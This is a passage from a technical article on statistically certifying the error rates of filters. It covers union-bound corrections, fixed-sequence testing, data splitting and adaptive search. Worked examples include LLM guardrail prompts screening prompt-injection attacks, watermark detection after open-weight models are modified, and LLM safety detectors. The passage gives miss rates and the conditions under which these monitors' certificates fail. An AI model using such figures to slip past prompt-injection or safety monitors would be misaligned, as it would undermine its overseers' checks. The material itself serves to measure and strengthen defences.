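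The correction has a larger effect on the smaller collection. At a 10% target, a prompt named in advance can miss up to 9 of the 149 Deepset attacks and still pass, but a prompt chosen from 20 candidates can miss only 5. A prompt with a true miss rate of 6% would meet the first limit in 60% of calibration sets and the second in only 11%. On BIPIA, which has 903 attacks, the limit falls proportionally less, from 78 misses (8.6%) to 67 (7.4%).

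The correction may therefore explain the two abstentions on Deepset, but it is less likely to explain the two on BIPIA. At the 20% target on BIPIA, the correction would have changed the outcome only if the best of the 20 prompts had missed between 150 and 164 attacks. Jawad and colleagues say an abstention can mean that there were too few examples or that no prompt in the pool was safe enough. Their adaptive procedure, CRISP, writes new prompts during the search and certified one in each of the twelve settings, so suitable prompts existed.

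CPS certifies only the miss rate. For benign requests, it guarantees only that the chosen prompt's true pass rate is within a margin of the best certified prompt's. With 897 benign examples, 20 prompts and a further 10% failure probability, that margin is 11.6 percentage points. With Deepset's 248 examples, it is 22 points. Jawad and colleagues leave open how to control missed attacks and over-blocking together. Statistically, 40 bounds would be enough, two per prompt, each with a 0.25% failure probability, but the pool would also have to contain a prompt that meets both targets.

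### How much of the caution comes from the correction?

*ShiftGuard* divides δ among many more candidates. Its classifier sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes and is right on 92.9% of test images. A rule then decides which predictions to accept, and the certificate bounds the error rate among those accepted. Each candidate rule combines one of 5 reliability scores, one of 21 thresholds for that score and one of 3 calibration sizes, which makes 315 candidates. With δ = 5%, each bound is therefore allowed a failure probability of about 0.016%. All the images are unperturbed.

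With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the rule based on entropy (how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes) accepted 84.8% of test images. The network misclassified 2.05% of those, less than half the permitted rate. The paper attributes this gap to requiring all 315 bounds to hold at once, but judging by the calibration counts, that correction seems to account for less than half of it.

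The chosen rule made 15 errors on the 846 calibration images it accepted, an observed rate of 1.8%. A 95% bound for a single rule fixed in advance would be 2.7%, so sampling uncertainty adds about 0.9 percentage points. Correcting for 315 rules adds another 1.3 points, raising the bound to 4.0%. This is one point below the 5% target, but no threshold on the grid gives a bound between the two. The next threshold accepts about 5% more of the images, including many less reliable predictions, which puts its bound above the target.

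The correction probably reduced the share of images the classifier accepted from about 90% to 85%. On the test set, the most reliable 90% of predictions contained 3.1% errors. At that rate, the next threshold would accept about 890 calibration images with 28 errors. A single fixed rule with those counts would have a bound of 4.3% and pass, but the corrected bound is 5.8%, which fails.

The effect was larger with 250 calibration images. To meet the 5% target with no errors, a rule chosen from 315 has to accept at least 171 images, while a single fixed rule needs only 59. Entropy still yielded a certified rule, which accepted 71% of test images. A weaker score, based on how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of its predicted class, yielded none. In the half of the test images that this score ranked most reliable, about 1% were errors, so half of the 250 calibration images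 would contain about one error on average. A single fixed rule that accepted that many images could make two errors and still pass, so the correction probably prevented this score from earning a certificate.

Part of this correction is hardly needed, because the union bound adds up the failure probabilities of *ShiftGuard*'s 315 rules as if no two could fail together, and many of the rules are related. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that when test results are strongly and positively related, the real chance of any false result is much smaller than the Bonferroni limit. At each calibration size, the thresholds for one score are nested, like those of the image filter. The 250 calibration images are part of the 500, which are part of the 1,000. Two of the five scores, entropy and the network's highest class probability, rank the test images almost identically, and a third combines those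 two.

The limit is also loose when most candidates are good. A configuration that meets the target can't produce a false pass, so only the others contribute to the risk. If 40 of the photo site's 100 configurations had a true FNR above 2%, the chance of passing any of them would be at most 40 × 0.05%, or 2%. The operator doesn't know in advance how many configurations miss the target, so the simple correction has to allow for all 100.

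A shorter list of rules would have tightened the bound in *ShiftGuard* somewhat. Deciding in advance to use only entropy with all 1,000 images would have left 21 rules, and the bound for the same 15 errors would have been 3.5% instead of 4.0%. *ShiftGuard* suggests using a smaller family or a valid scheme for testing rules in sequence, but does not try either.

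## When can the correction be smaller or dropped?

The union bound does not account for how closely the photo site's configurations are related. An operator can test each configuration less strictly at the same δ by using those relations, or by choosing the configuration on one set of data and computing the certificate on another.

### Every configuration as a hypothesis

The general frame is *Learn then Test*, in which Angelopoulos and colleagues attach one hypothesis to each configuration: "its error rate exceeds α". The operator may use the configuration only if the calibration data contradict that hypothesis strongly enough. A p-value measures the strength. For configuration j with k_j misses among n images, it is

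v_j = P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k_j )

The value v_j is the chance that a filter with a miss rate of exactly α would do at least as well as configuration j. For 12 misses in 1,000 and α = 2%, it is 3.8%. A configuration passes a test at level δ if v_j is at most δ, which is the same as having a Clopper–Pearson bound of at most α.

A rule then turns the 100 p-values into a list of certified configurations. Any rule is acceptable if the list contains a bad configuration with probability at most δ, even when the p-values depend on one another. The Bonferroni correction is one such rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the operator can choose from the list just as freely under any of the others.

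Any valid p-value also works in this framework. For graded losses, the same paper combines Hoeffding's and Bentkus's inequalities. For the image filter, this combination would permit 10 misses instead of 12.

δ doesn't have to be divided between the two error rates if both targets are tested as one hypothesis, such as "the FNR exceeds 2% or the FPR exceeds 5%". A configuration is then certified only if it passes the tests for both limits. A bad configuration exceeds at least one limit and passes the test for that limit with probability at most δ, so each test can run at the full level. A configuration named in advance may then have 12 misses and 38 false alarms, instead of the 11 and 36 allowed when δ is divided. However, the operator learns only that both targets are met and gets no joint numerical bounds.

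### Holm's step-down method

In 1979 the statistician Sture Holm published a rule that improves on Bonferroni without any further assumption. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with a rising series of levels:

δ/K, δ/(K − 1), δ/(K − 2), …, δ

The method stops at the first p-value that is above its level and certifies every configuration before that point.

To see why this is valid, suppose that B of the K configurations are bad, and consider the first bad one that the method certifies. Until then it has certified at most K − B configurations, all of them good, so at least B remain and the current level is at most δ/B. By the union bound over the B bad configurations, the chance that any of them has a p-value of δ/B or less is at most δ.

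Holm's method passes every configuration that Bonferroni passes, because none of its levels is below δ/K. The improvement can be small. On the photo site's grid, with only the FNR to certify, a configuration can have at most 6 misses at first. Once 30 configurations have passed, the level rises to δ/70, or 0.0714%, which allows 7 misses because their p-value is 0.0712%. Eight misses are allowed only after 75 configurations have passed.

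Holm's first test uses the same level as Bonferroni's, so if Bonferroni certifies no configuration, neither does Holm. For an operator who needs just one usable configuration, Holm's only benefit is a longer list of certified configurations to choose from, though the added ones may block fewer permitted images.

### Testing thresholds in order

The correction can shrink much more when the candidates are thresholds at a single noise level. Raising the threshold can never lower the true miss rate, because it can only add misses. In fixed-sequence testing, the operator tests the 20 thresholds from lowest to highest, each at the full δ = 5%, and stops at the first failure.

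Let t* be the lowest threshold on the grid whose true miss rate is above 2%. Every threshold below t* meets the target, so returning one of those is never a mistake. To return t* or anything higher, the procedure has to reach t* and pass it. Therefore

P( false certificate ) ≤ P( t* passes its test ) ≤ δ

The other bad thresholds do not increase this probability, so the operator can use 20 thresholds or 2,000 and still allow each one up to 12 misses in 1,000.

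The proof also holds for the robust FNR, because raising the threshold can only add images whose worst-case score falls below it. For the FPR, the order is reversed, from the highest threshold to the lowest, because lowering the threshold can only add false alarms.

Bonferroni is much stricter than necessary here. With 20 thresholds, it tests each at 0.25%, which permits 8 misses. Because the thresholds are nested, the chance of a false certificate at that noise level is then at most 0.19%, although the operator was willing to accept 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with fixed-sequence testing, the chance of certifying any bad configuration equals the chance that the first bad one passes, which can be close to δ.

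Detectors built from several rules can be nested too. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider a search that flags an item if any rule in a list flags it. Dropping rules from the end of the list saves reviewers' time but can only increase what the search misses. Their procedure starts with every rule and removes them step by step until a test fails. With a 1% target and ten versions, each tested on a separate sample that must contain no misses, the procedure needs at most 2,990 labels, and fewer if it stops early. The union bound requires 5,280. The versions can also share a sample, since the proof depends on only one test.

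### Orders that are not nested

Fixed-sequence testing remains valid even when the error rate rises and falls along the list, provided the operator fixes the order without using the calibration data and stops at the first failure. The first bad configuration in the list must pass its test before it or any later configuration can be certified. A poor order doesn't affect validity, but it may end the procedure before it reaches the good configurations.

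Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this version. A language model emits an answer only if a reliability score reaches a cut-off, and the certificate bounds the average error among emitted answers. Lowering the cut-off can raise or lower this average, because the newly admitted answers may be better or worse than the earlier ones. The procedure tests a grid of 200 cut-offs in order, starting with the strictest, each at δ = 10%.

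Starting with the strictest cut-off has a disadvantage here because it leaves few emitted answers to test, whereas every threshold of the image filter is tested on all 1,000 prohibited images. Kotte requires at least 20 emitted answers. But with a 10% target, its version of Hoeffding's inequality can't certify a cut-off with fewer than 150, even if all of them are correct, so a scan that starts below 150 fails at its first step. Across 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target, the Hoeffding version certified 51 at strict targets, and a test based on sequential betting certified 80. The paper attributes the failures mainly to models that are wrong too often, but early stops may have contributed.

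Kotte proves that a model whose error rate μ is above the target α must withhold at least a share (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers to meet the target, however good the testing is. For example, a model with a 24% error rate and a 10% target must withhold at least 15.6%. Each scan covers only the cut-offs for one score, so someone who ran scans for six scores and kept whichever succeeded would need δ/6 for each.

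Continuing past a failure is safe only when the errors are nested. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that continues past failures and is meant to control errors among accepted answers. The method keeps a running total as the cut-off loosens, adding 1 − α for each wrong answer and subtracting α for each correct one. It takes the loosest cut-off at which the total is −1 or less, even if the total was above −1 at some stricter cut-offs. Wang and colleagues construct an exact example with independent data in which this method exceeds its target error rate.

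Their repair splits the data into three sets. It uses the first to propose L starting cut-offs and the second to certify them with a union bound over all L. It may then use the third to loosen the selected cut-off by a limited number of steps. The final guarantee is for the error rate averaged over the third set, so it is weaker than a certificate for the cut-off the operator deploys.

### Reading the threshold off the scores

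The photo site doesn't need a grid of thresholds at all. For one noise level, the operator can sort the 1,000 worst-case scores of the prohibited images and use the k-th smallest as the threshold. The filter then misses at most k − 1 calibration images, those with lower scores. The rule is to take the largest k for which

P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k − 1 ) ≤ δ

The proof resembles the one for a grid. Let c be the highest threshold whose robust FNR is at most α. The chosen threshold is too high only if it exceeds c, in which case at most k − 1 of the n scores are c or lower. Each score is c or lower with probability at least α, so the probability of this event is at most P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k − 1 ), which the rule keeps at or below δ.

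For n = 1,000 and α = 2%, the binomial probabilities are as follows.

| Misses allowed, k − 1 | P( Bin(1,000, 2%) ≤ k − 1 ) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.023% |
| 7 | 0.071% |
| 9 | 0.47% |
| 10 | 1.02% |
| 12 | 3.76% |
| 13 | 6.42% |

At δ = 5%, the operator can use the 13th smallest score and accept 12 misses. At δ/100 = 0.05%, the limit would be the 7th smallest score and 6 misses.

Randomized smoothing gives the operator only a lower bound on each image's worst-case score, computed from noisy copies of the image. The operator can safely sort these bounds in place of the worst-case scores, because doing so can only make the threshold stricter. If each bound may fail with probability a = 0.1%, applying the rule with a target of α(1 − a), or 1.998%, accounts for the extra risk and still allows 12 misses.

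Tong and colleagues introduced this order-statistic rule for Neyman–Pearson classification. Their version is the mirror image of the one here because they limit false positives, so their threshold comes from the high end of the benign scores. Their algorithm trains a scoring model on half of the protected class and sets the threshold with the other half. It can also repeat the split several times and combine the resulting classifiers by vote, but their proposition covers only a single split.

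Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, apply the rule to neural networks that screen molecules for properties such as the ability to cause mutations. They report that without the rule, leading networks of this type can exceed the intended error limit in 70–90% of repeated experiments, compared with the roughly 50% expected from a threshold set exactly at the observed limit. With the rule, their classifiers stayed within the limit on four data sets.

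### Bounding all thresholds at once

The order-statistic rule certifies one target. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound gives the operator an upper limit on the miss rate at every threshold simultaneously. If F(t) is the true share of images with scores below t and F̂(t) the observed share, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for δ up to one half,

F(t) ≤ F̂(t) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) for every t

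For 1,000 images and δ = 5%, the margin is 3.87 percentage points, the same as Hoeffding's margin for a single threshold, so covering infinitely many thresholds doesn't widen it. Like Hoeffding's margin, it is unsuitable for rare errors. For 12 misses, the limit is 5.07%, while a union bound over the 20 thresholds using the exact binomial formula gives about 2.5%.

For rates near 50%, the comparison reverses, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound is tighter than the exact formula with a union bound over 20 thresholds, which has a margin of about 4.4 points. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound therefore suits an operator who wants to plot the whole curve of miss rates, but it helps little in certifying rare errors.

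Angelopoulos and colleagues derive versions of the bound that shrink the margin for low error rates, and extend them to graded losses. In their calculations for one graded loss, these bounds remained very conservative until the calibration set reached about 100,000 examples, while testing configurations one by one needed far less data.

### Five noise levels instead of 100 configurations

The noise levels have no natural order, so the operator must still correct for the choice between them. The 100 configurations form only five ordered sequences of thresholds, one for each noise level. If the operator tests the thresholds in each sequence at level δ/5 = 1%, each sequence produces a false certificate with probability at most 1%. The probability of any false certificate is then at most 5% by the union bound.

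The last column below gives the chance that a configuration with a true miss rate of 1% stays within the limit.

| Procedure for the 2% FNR target | Level of each test | Misses allowed in 1,000 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration named in advance | 5% | 12 | 79% |
| Ordered thresholds at 5 noise levels | 1% | 9 | 46% |
| Union bound over 100 configurations | 0.05% | 6 | 13% |

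With ten misses, the filter narrowly fails certification because the p-value is 1.02%. If the filter misses nothing, 228 images are enough to certify the target, compared with 377 under the full correction and 149 for a single configuration.

Adding the FPR target of 5% doubles the number of sequences to ten. At each noise level, one sequence tests the FNR from the lowest threshold up and another tests the FPR from the highest threshold down, each at the 0.5% level. A threshold that passes in both sequences may have up to 9 misses and 32 false alarms, compared with 6 and 27 under the full correction for 200 bounds. Combining both targets into a single hypothesis, as described earlier, doesn't avoid the doubling, because neither end of the combined sequence is a safe place to start. Low thresholds tend to fail on false alarms and high ones on misses.

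More elaborate schemes transfer the unused allowance from one sequence to another. Angelopoulos and colleagues adopt a method from medical statistics that transfers the share of δ from each configuration that passes to others, following the arrows of a diagram drawn in advance. Holm's method and fixed-sequence testing are both special cases. In one design for a two-dimensional grid, if every configuration in a row passes, the row's share goes to the next row. The photo site could then test the next noise level at 2% and allow 10 misses. But this requires even the highest threshold at the first noise level to pass, which is unlikely if the grid includes thresholds that let many prohibited images through.

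The operator could instead use separate data to rank all 100 configurations from most to least promising. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this for an object detector with three adjustable settings and three error measures. They use one part of the calibration data to choose a path through the grid of settings and the other part to test configurations along it. For the photo site, the operator could test each configuration on the path against both targets at the full 5%, with 12 misses and 38 false alarms allowed.

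However, if the first configuration on such a path fails the FNR test, the procedure certifies nothing. This happens in 21% of calibration sets even when that configuration has a true miss rate of 1%. Starting at several points on the path makes this less likely, but it requires dividing δ by the number of starting points.

### Choosing on one half and certifying on the other

Splitting the prohibited images lets the operator drop the correction without relying on any structure among the configurations. The operator compares all the candidates on 500 images, selects one, and counts its misses on the other 500. The choice is fixed before anyone examines the second half, so the plain bound holds there at the full δ for any number of candidates.

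The split weakens the bound by halving the sample, while the union bound weakens it by dividing δ. Suppose the selected configuration misses nothing. The two upper bounds are

split: 1 − δ^(2/n)

union bound on all the data: 1 − (δ/K)^(1/n)

The split gives the lower bound when δ^(2/n) is larger than (δ/K)^(1/n). Raising both sides to the power n turns this into δ² > δ/K, or

K > 1/δ

With δ = 5%, splitting the calibration data in half, one half for choosing and the other for certifying, gives a smaller bound than the correction when there are more than 20 candidates. This break-even point does not depend on n or α. For the photo site's 100 configurations, splitting in half gives a bound of 0.60% instead of 0.76%. Using 250 images for the choice and 750 for the certificate lowers the break-even point to three candidates and the bound to 0.40%, but gives the operator less evidence for choosing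 well.

If the operator also uses the order of the thresholds, K is effectively 5, which is below 20, and all 1,000 images give a bound of 0.46%. This is tighter than the bound from the even split, and no images have to be set aside for choosing the configuration.

The pattern is similar when the filter misses some images. For a 2% target, the selected configuration can miss at most 4 of its 500 certification images. If its true miss rate is 1%, it passes in 44% of cases, about as often as under the ordered tests. But the ordered tests give every noise level a chance to pass, while a split tests only the selected configuration. If each of the five levels had a configuration with a 1% miss rate and these made independent mistakes, at least one would pass the ordered tests in about 95% of calibration sets.

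Splitting the data also leaves the operator without a fallback if the chosen configuration fails on the second half. Testing the second choice on the same 500 images gives another chance to pass by luck, and so does drawing a new random split. An operator who wants a fallback can choose, for example, three configurations on the first half and test each on the second half at δ/3, which lowers the number of misses allowed from 4 to 3.

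### A certificate that was valid but uninformative

Using fresh data protects a certificate from the effects of choosing a configuration, but the bound can still be too loose to be useful. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2027), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, study language models whose released weights add a watermark to generated text. Anyone who downloads such a model can modify it, and they wanted to bound how often the detector then misses the watermark. They used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each in four versions: unmodified, compressed to lower numerical precision, with 30% of the weights removed, and briefly fine-tuned on web text.

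They used one set of generated texts to select a parameter of the bound for each version. They used the same texts to pick, for each model, the version with the most misses among those that still predicted ordinary text well. For both models, this was the fine-tuned version. They then fixed these choices and computed the certificates on fresh texts, 250 for each modified version and 500 for each unmodified one. Since they certified all eight versions, they used δ/8, or 0.625%, for each bound.

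All eight upper bounds on the miss rate were 100%. The detector missed 71% of the separate test texts from the fine-tuned Llama model and 88% of those from the fine-tuned Mistral model, so high bounds were inevitable for these two. But it missed only 5.2% and 14.6% of the test texts from the unmodified models.

The bound is the sum of two terms, and this result comes from the second, not from the split or the division by eight. The first term, for sampling error, was only 2.0 percentage points with 250 texts and 1.0 with 500. The second is an upper limit on how much a change of the measured size, in any direction, could damage the detector's evidence. It was so large that the total had to be capped at 100%.

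A plain count of misses on the fresh texts would probably have been more informative. Each text gives a yes-or-no outcome from a frozen model, so the Clopper–Pearson formula applies. If the certification texts had the same miss rates as the test texts, the formula at the same 0.625% level would give an upper bound on the miss rate of about 8% for the unmodified Llama model and 78% for the fine-tuned one.

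### Choosing from benign examples alone

The calibration set contains both prohibited and permitted images. If the operator chooses a configuration using only the permitted images, the certificate for its FNR needs no correction, because the prohibited images are still a random sample that did not influence the choice.

The FPR does need a correction, because the chosen configuration may have few false alarms by luck. If δ is split equally between the two error rates, each gets 2.5%. The FNR bound then allows 11 misses for the 2% target. The FPR bound has to cover all 100 candidates with its 2.5%, and it allows 27 false alarms, or 32 if the operator uses the order of the thresholds.

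The operator can use permitted images to set the threshold at each noise level, for example as low as the FPR target permits, but not to find which noise level catches the most prohibited images. The five resulting configurations have similar FPRs, so the operator has to pick a noise level on other grounds, such as earlier experiments, or test all five on the prohibited images at 0.5% each. Testing all five allows 9 misses, the same as the ordered tests.

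Some detectors need only benign data. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) build one in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* that learns what safe inputs look like inside a language model and flags inputs that differ too much from them. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, one version scored a random unsafe input above a random safe one about 94% of the time, compared with 97% for a detector trained on both kinds. If its threshold and all its other settings were chosen using only safe inputs, a labelled set of unsafe inputs would give a bound on its miss rate with no correction for choosing a configuration.

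The paper also describes a variant that adjusts the scores using a small labelled set of unsafe inputs. Because those inputs have influenced the detector, the operator can't use them to certify it and would need others. The 94% figure was also measured with unsafe inputs, so anyone who used such figures to choose a layer or a scoring rule would have to keep those inputs out of the certificate too.

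The attack and benign examples must also be independent samples. Developers often make attack examples by inserting malicious instructions into harmless documents. If the same documents serve as the benign examples, a configuration that happens to do well on them may also do unusually well on the attacks, so the miss count is no longer independent of the choice of configuration.

### Changing the order, the target or the claim

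Fixed-sequence testing loses its guarantee if the operator sorts the configurations by their results on the calibration set. The configuration with the luckiest result is then tested first at the full δ, exactly as it would be without a correction. Continuing down a list of unrelated configurations after one fails has a similar effect, since each later test adds another chance of a false certificate.

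The operator must also fix the target in advance. Suppose the operator applies the order-statistic rule with α = 2%, finds that the threshold blocks too many permitted images, and tries again with 3% and then 4%. Each attempt has up to a 5% chance of giving a false certificate, and the operator stops at whichever looks best. It would be valid to name five possible targets beforehand and use δ/5 for each. With five noise levels, each test would then run at δ/25, or 0.2%, and the 2% target would allow 8 misses.

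Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that a pass or fail at one target certifies nothing about another. They recommend simultaneous bounds for anyone who may want to revise the target later. They also note that stopping partway through a fixed list of tests is safe, unlike using the labels seen so far to decide how many more to collect.

An operator who wants a numerical bound for every configuration can't use the ordered tests either. Suppose the tests certify all thresholds up to one with 12 misses, and the operator then prefers a lower threshold with 3. The certificate for that threshold is still "at most 2%". The plain bound for 3 misses would be 0.77%, but it applies only to a configuration chosen in advance. A union bound over the 20 thresholds at that noise level gives about 1.2%.

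## What if new configurations are designed after seeing calibration results?

The corrections described so far require the operator to fix the list of configurations before examining the calibration labels. In practice, people often test a few filters, study the results, build better ones and test those on the same images. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that statistical theory assumes analysts choose their hypotheses before gathering the data, whereas in reality they form new hypotheses from earlier results.

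### Counting filters that nobody built

Suppose the photo site's operator tests 10 filters on the 1,000 prohibited images, retrains the one with the fewest misses in 10 new ways, and tests the new versions on the same images. The operator has tried 20 filters. With a different calibration set, however, another filter might have won the first round, and the second round would then have consisted of 10 other filters. There are ten possible winners, so the search could have produced

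10 + 10 × 10 = 110 filters

The union bound must cover all 110 possible filters, because it requires a list that doesn't depend on the calibration images, and the choice of which 20 to try did depend on them. For a 2% target, dividing δ by 110 permits 6 misses, while dividing it by 20 would permit 8.

The figure of 110 applies when only the winner's identity affects the second round. If the new designs depend on all ten miss counts, each from 0 to 1,000, the first round has about 10^30 possible results. Even a filter that misses nothing then gets an upper bound of 7.2%, instead of 0.77%. If the operator also looks at the missed images, there are even more possible results.

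Correcting only for the number of configurations tested can give an upper bound that is far too low. Suppose the operator starts with 1,001 worthless rules, each of which flags an image according to one bit of a scrambled code computed from the file. Every rule misses half of all prohibited images, but by chance each catches slightly more or slightly fewer than 500 of the calibration images. The operator reverses the rules that caught fewer than 500 and then takes a majority vote of all 1,001. The vote still misses half of new prohibited images, but it misses only about 21% of the calibration images, because nearly every rule now catches more than half of them. Dividing δ by the 1,002 configurations tested gives an upper bound of about 27%, which is almost always false. A union bound over all 2^1,001 possible combinations of reversals gives about 77%, which is true but too high to be useful.

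### Restricting what the search can learn

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned this counting into a general method. If k bits are enough to write down everything the designer has learned from the calibration data, there are at most 2^k possible messages. Each message leads to one next configuration, which could have been worked out before anyone drew the data. If a bound for a fixed configuration fails with probability at most b, then

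P( the bound for the next configuration is false ) ≤ 2^k × b

The correction therefore shrinks if the designer learns less. Suppose a colleague keeps the calibration images and tells the operator only whether each new filter passes. The operator designs up to five filters and stops at the first pass. Each new filter is designed only if all the earlier ones failed, so there are only five possible filters. Each test can run at δ/5, which allows 9 misses. If the operator keeps designing after a pass, each design can depend on every earlier pass or failure, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible filters and the limit drops to 7 misses.

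The reusable holdout in the 2015 paper lets the designer learn somewhat more. Its main algorithm, Thresholdout, uses a training set that the designer can inspect freely and a holdout set that stays hidden. For each configuration, it checks whether the error rates on the two sets differ by more than a tolerance, to which it adds random noise. If they don't, the designer receives the training error rate and learns only that the two rates are close. If they do, the designer receives the holdout error rate with noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero. The proof relies on differential privacy, which here means that the noise makes the answers almost insensitive to any single holdout example, so the designer can't tailor a configuration to the holdout set.

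In theory, Thresholdout can check a number of configurations that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided few of them overfit, but the constants are large. For 100 configurations, accuracy to within 10 percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the paper's theorem requires about 1.4 million examples. Testing each configuration on its own fresh sample would give the same accuracy with 41,500 examples in total.

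### Guess-and-Check

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) tightened such worst-case bounds but found that they still needed very large samples to improve on using fresh data. The bounds must hold even when an analyst deliberately tries to overfit, which most analysts don't do. The paper's alternative, Guess-and-Check, makes the correction depend on how often overfitting appears.

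The analyst produces a guess, consisting of an estimate and a margin of error, by any method that uses only the training part of the data. The algorithm compares the guess with the holdout data. If they agree closely enough, it releases the guess unchanged. Otherwise it releases the holdout estimate, rounded to a grid, and records a failure. Rounding limits how many different values the algorithm can release after a failure.

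The guarantee comes from a union bound over every possible history of passes, failures and rounded values. Twenty checks have about a million possible sequences of passes and failures, but only 190 contain exactly two failures. Each failure also multiplies the number of histories by the number of points on its rounding grid. The union bound therefore covers few histories when the analyst's guesses are usually right, and the algorithm does not have to fix the number of checks in advance.

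Rogers and colleagues tested the method with up to 40,000 questions, some of which they designed to exploit earlier answers. Their algorithm answered roughly 100 times as many questions as the best worst-case bound allows for a method that only adds noise. With at least 2,000 examples, it also answered more questions than a method that uses fresh samples. In one run with 30,000 examples, the check failed only four times in 40,000 questions.

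### CRISP, a search that writes its own prompts

CPS, which certified a fixed pool of 20 guardrail prompts, can't help if none of them is suitable. In CRISP, Jawad and colleagues use Guess-and-Check to write new prompts guided by certification results. In each round, a language model proposes up to two prompts. It rewrites the certified prompt that lets through the most benign training examples to block fewer of them, and the uncertified prompt with the lowest training miss rate to catch attacks it has been missing. The model receives a few examples of correct and incorrect decisions, all from the training data.

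Each new prompt then goes through the following steps.

1. CRISP computes a Clopper–Pearson bound on the miss rate from the training attacks. If the bound is above the target, CRISP leaves the prompt uncertified without using the certification attacks, so this rejection costs nothing.
2. Otherwise, it computes the same bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, the check passes and CRISP releases the training bound. The search learns only that the check passed.
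3. If the check fails, CRISP rounds the certification miss rate down to a grid and adds the training margin. It chooses the grid spacing so that the sum is still a valid upper bound. If no spacing is fine enough, the search ends.

The final choice is the certified prompt that lets through the most benign certification examples, which the search has not touched until then.

The proof imagines the search as a tree. With the training data and the language model's random numbers held fixed, each history of check results leads to one next prompt, so someone could draw the whole tree before seeing a certification attack. Those attacks determine only which branch the search follows. After i checks with f failures, the next bound may fail with probability

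δ × c(i) × c(f) / N, where c(j) = 6 / ( π² (j + 1)² )

N is the number of histories with i checks and f failures, and the values of c(j) sum to 1 over all j. These probabilities therefore sum to at most δ over the entire tree.

With δ = 10%, the first check runs at a level of 3.7%, and after five passes the sixth runs at 0.10%. If one of those five checks had instead failed and released a value from a grid of 251 points, N would be 5 × 251 = 1,255, and the sixth check's level would be 0.00002%. The bounds depend on the logarithm of the level, so they change much less than the level does. With 301 training attacks and a 20% target, the drop from 0.10% to 0.00002% reduces the number of training misses allowed from 39 to 27.

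The training set restricts the search because its bound also has to be below the target. The Deepset collection of prompt injections has only 58 training attacks. With a 10% target, CRISP can run at most four checks on it. The fourth requires a prompt that misses none of the 58 attacks, and after that even such a prompt would not bring the training bound below 10%.

Jawad and colleagues report that all the prompts CRISP certified in the 12 prompt-injection settings met their targets on test data. The table shows the test results for the four settings where CPS abstained.

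| Screening model and data | Target | Missed attacks | Benign requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, Deepset | 10% | 2% | 83% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | 10% | 1% | 78% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | 20% | 14% | 85% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, Deepset | 10% | 4% | 94% |

CRISP isn't always better than CPS. With gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA and a 10% target, CRISP's prompt let through 58% of benign requests, compared with 84% for the prompt from CPS. Longer searches also bring diminishing returns. In one run with a 20% target, a single rewrite was enough to get a certificate, but the prompt let through only half of the benign test requests. Ten rounds raised this to 83%, and another 30 rounds did not change the chosen prompt.

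### Does 49 out of 49 confirm a 90% guarantee?

A single test result can't show how often certificates are true, so Jawad and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA, with a 20% target and δ = 10%. CRISP abstained on one split. The 49 prompts it certified all met the target on their test data, with a mean miss rate of 9%. With a 30% target, CRISP certified a prompt on all 50 splits, and all 50 prompts met the target, with a mean miss rate of 15%.

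The 49 trials were not independent, because each split drew 600 attacks from the same pool of about 1,500, and any two splits had about 40% of their attacks in common. If the trials had been independent and the true success rate exactly 90%, the probability of 49 successes would have been only 0.6%. The repetitions are better evidence of how CRISP behaves when this collection is reshuffled than of how it would behave on newly collected attacks.

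Each test set also contained only about 120 attacks. A prompt with a true miss rate of 21% would have a false certificate, but it would still miss 20% or less of the attacks in such a test about 45% of the time. This probably matters little here, since the mean miss rate of 9% suggests that few prompts came close to the 20% limit.

The low mean also makes the experiment an easy test. Each split had about 120 training attacks, of which a prompt could miss at most 15 (12.5%) at the first check and 9 (7.5%) at the eleventh, if no check had failed. Both limits are far below the 20% target, so a procedure with a mistake in its correction could be just as strict by accident and also succeed 49 times. A harder test would use prompts with true miss rates slightly above 20% and count how often CRISP certifies them. The experiment is good evidence that CRISP is cautious on this data, but the proof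 is the reason to believe the 90% figure.

### Weights fixed in advance

CRISP divides δ among histories. The operator can instead divide δ among configurations, using the unequal shares described earlier, even if the search could produce infinitely many. Before the search, the operator gives each possible configuration h a share δ × w(h), where the weights w(h) sum to at most 1. The search can then proceed in any way and use any information. The difficulty is giving enough weight to the configuration that the search will eventually choose.

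One way to assign weights is by length of description. The operator picks a binary code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and gives a configuration with an L-bit codeword the weight 2^(−L). Kraft's inequality, a standard result about such codes, ensures that the weights sum to at most 1. The number of error-free examples needed becomes

n ≥ ( ln(1/δ) + L ln 2 ) / ln( 1/(1 − α) )

For a 2% target, each extra bit requires about 34 more images. Naming one of K configurations takes about log₂ K bits, which gives each a weight of 1/K and reproduces the Bonferroni correction. For K = 100, that is 6.6 bits, or 228 more images, which raises the number needed from 149 for one configuration to 377 for 100.

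Longer descriptions require more attacks to certify. A prompt of 500 characters, stored at 8 bits each, takes 4,000 bits. Certifying a 20% miss rate with δ = 10% would then require more than 12,000 attacks without a miss. Compressing the text would help, but CRISP avoids the dependence on prompt length by counting the results that could lead to a prompt instead of all the prompts that someone could write.

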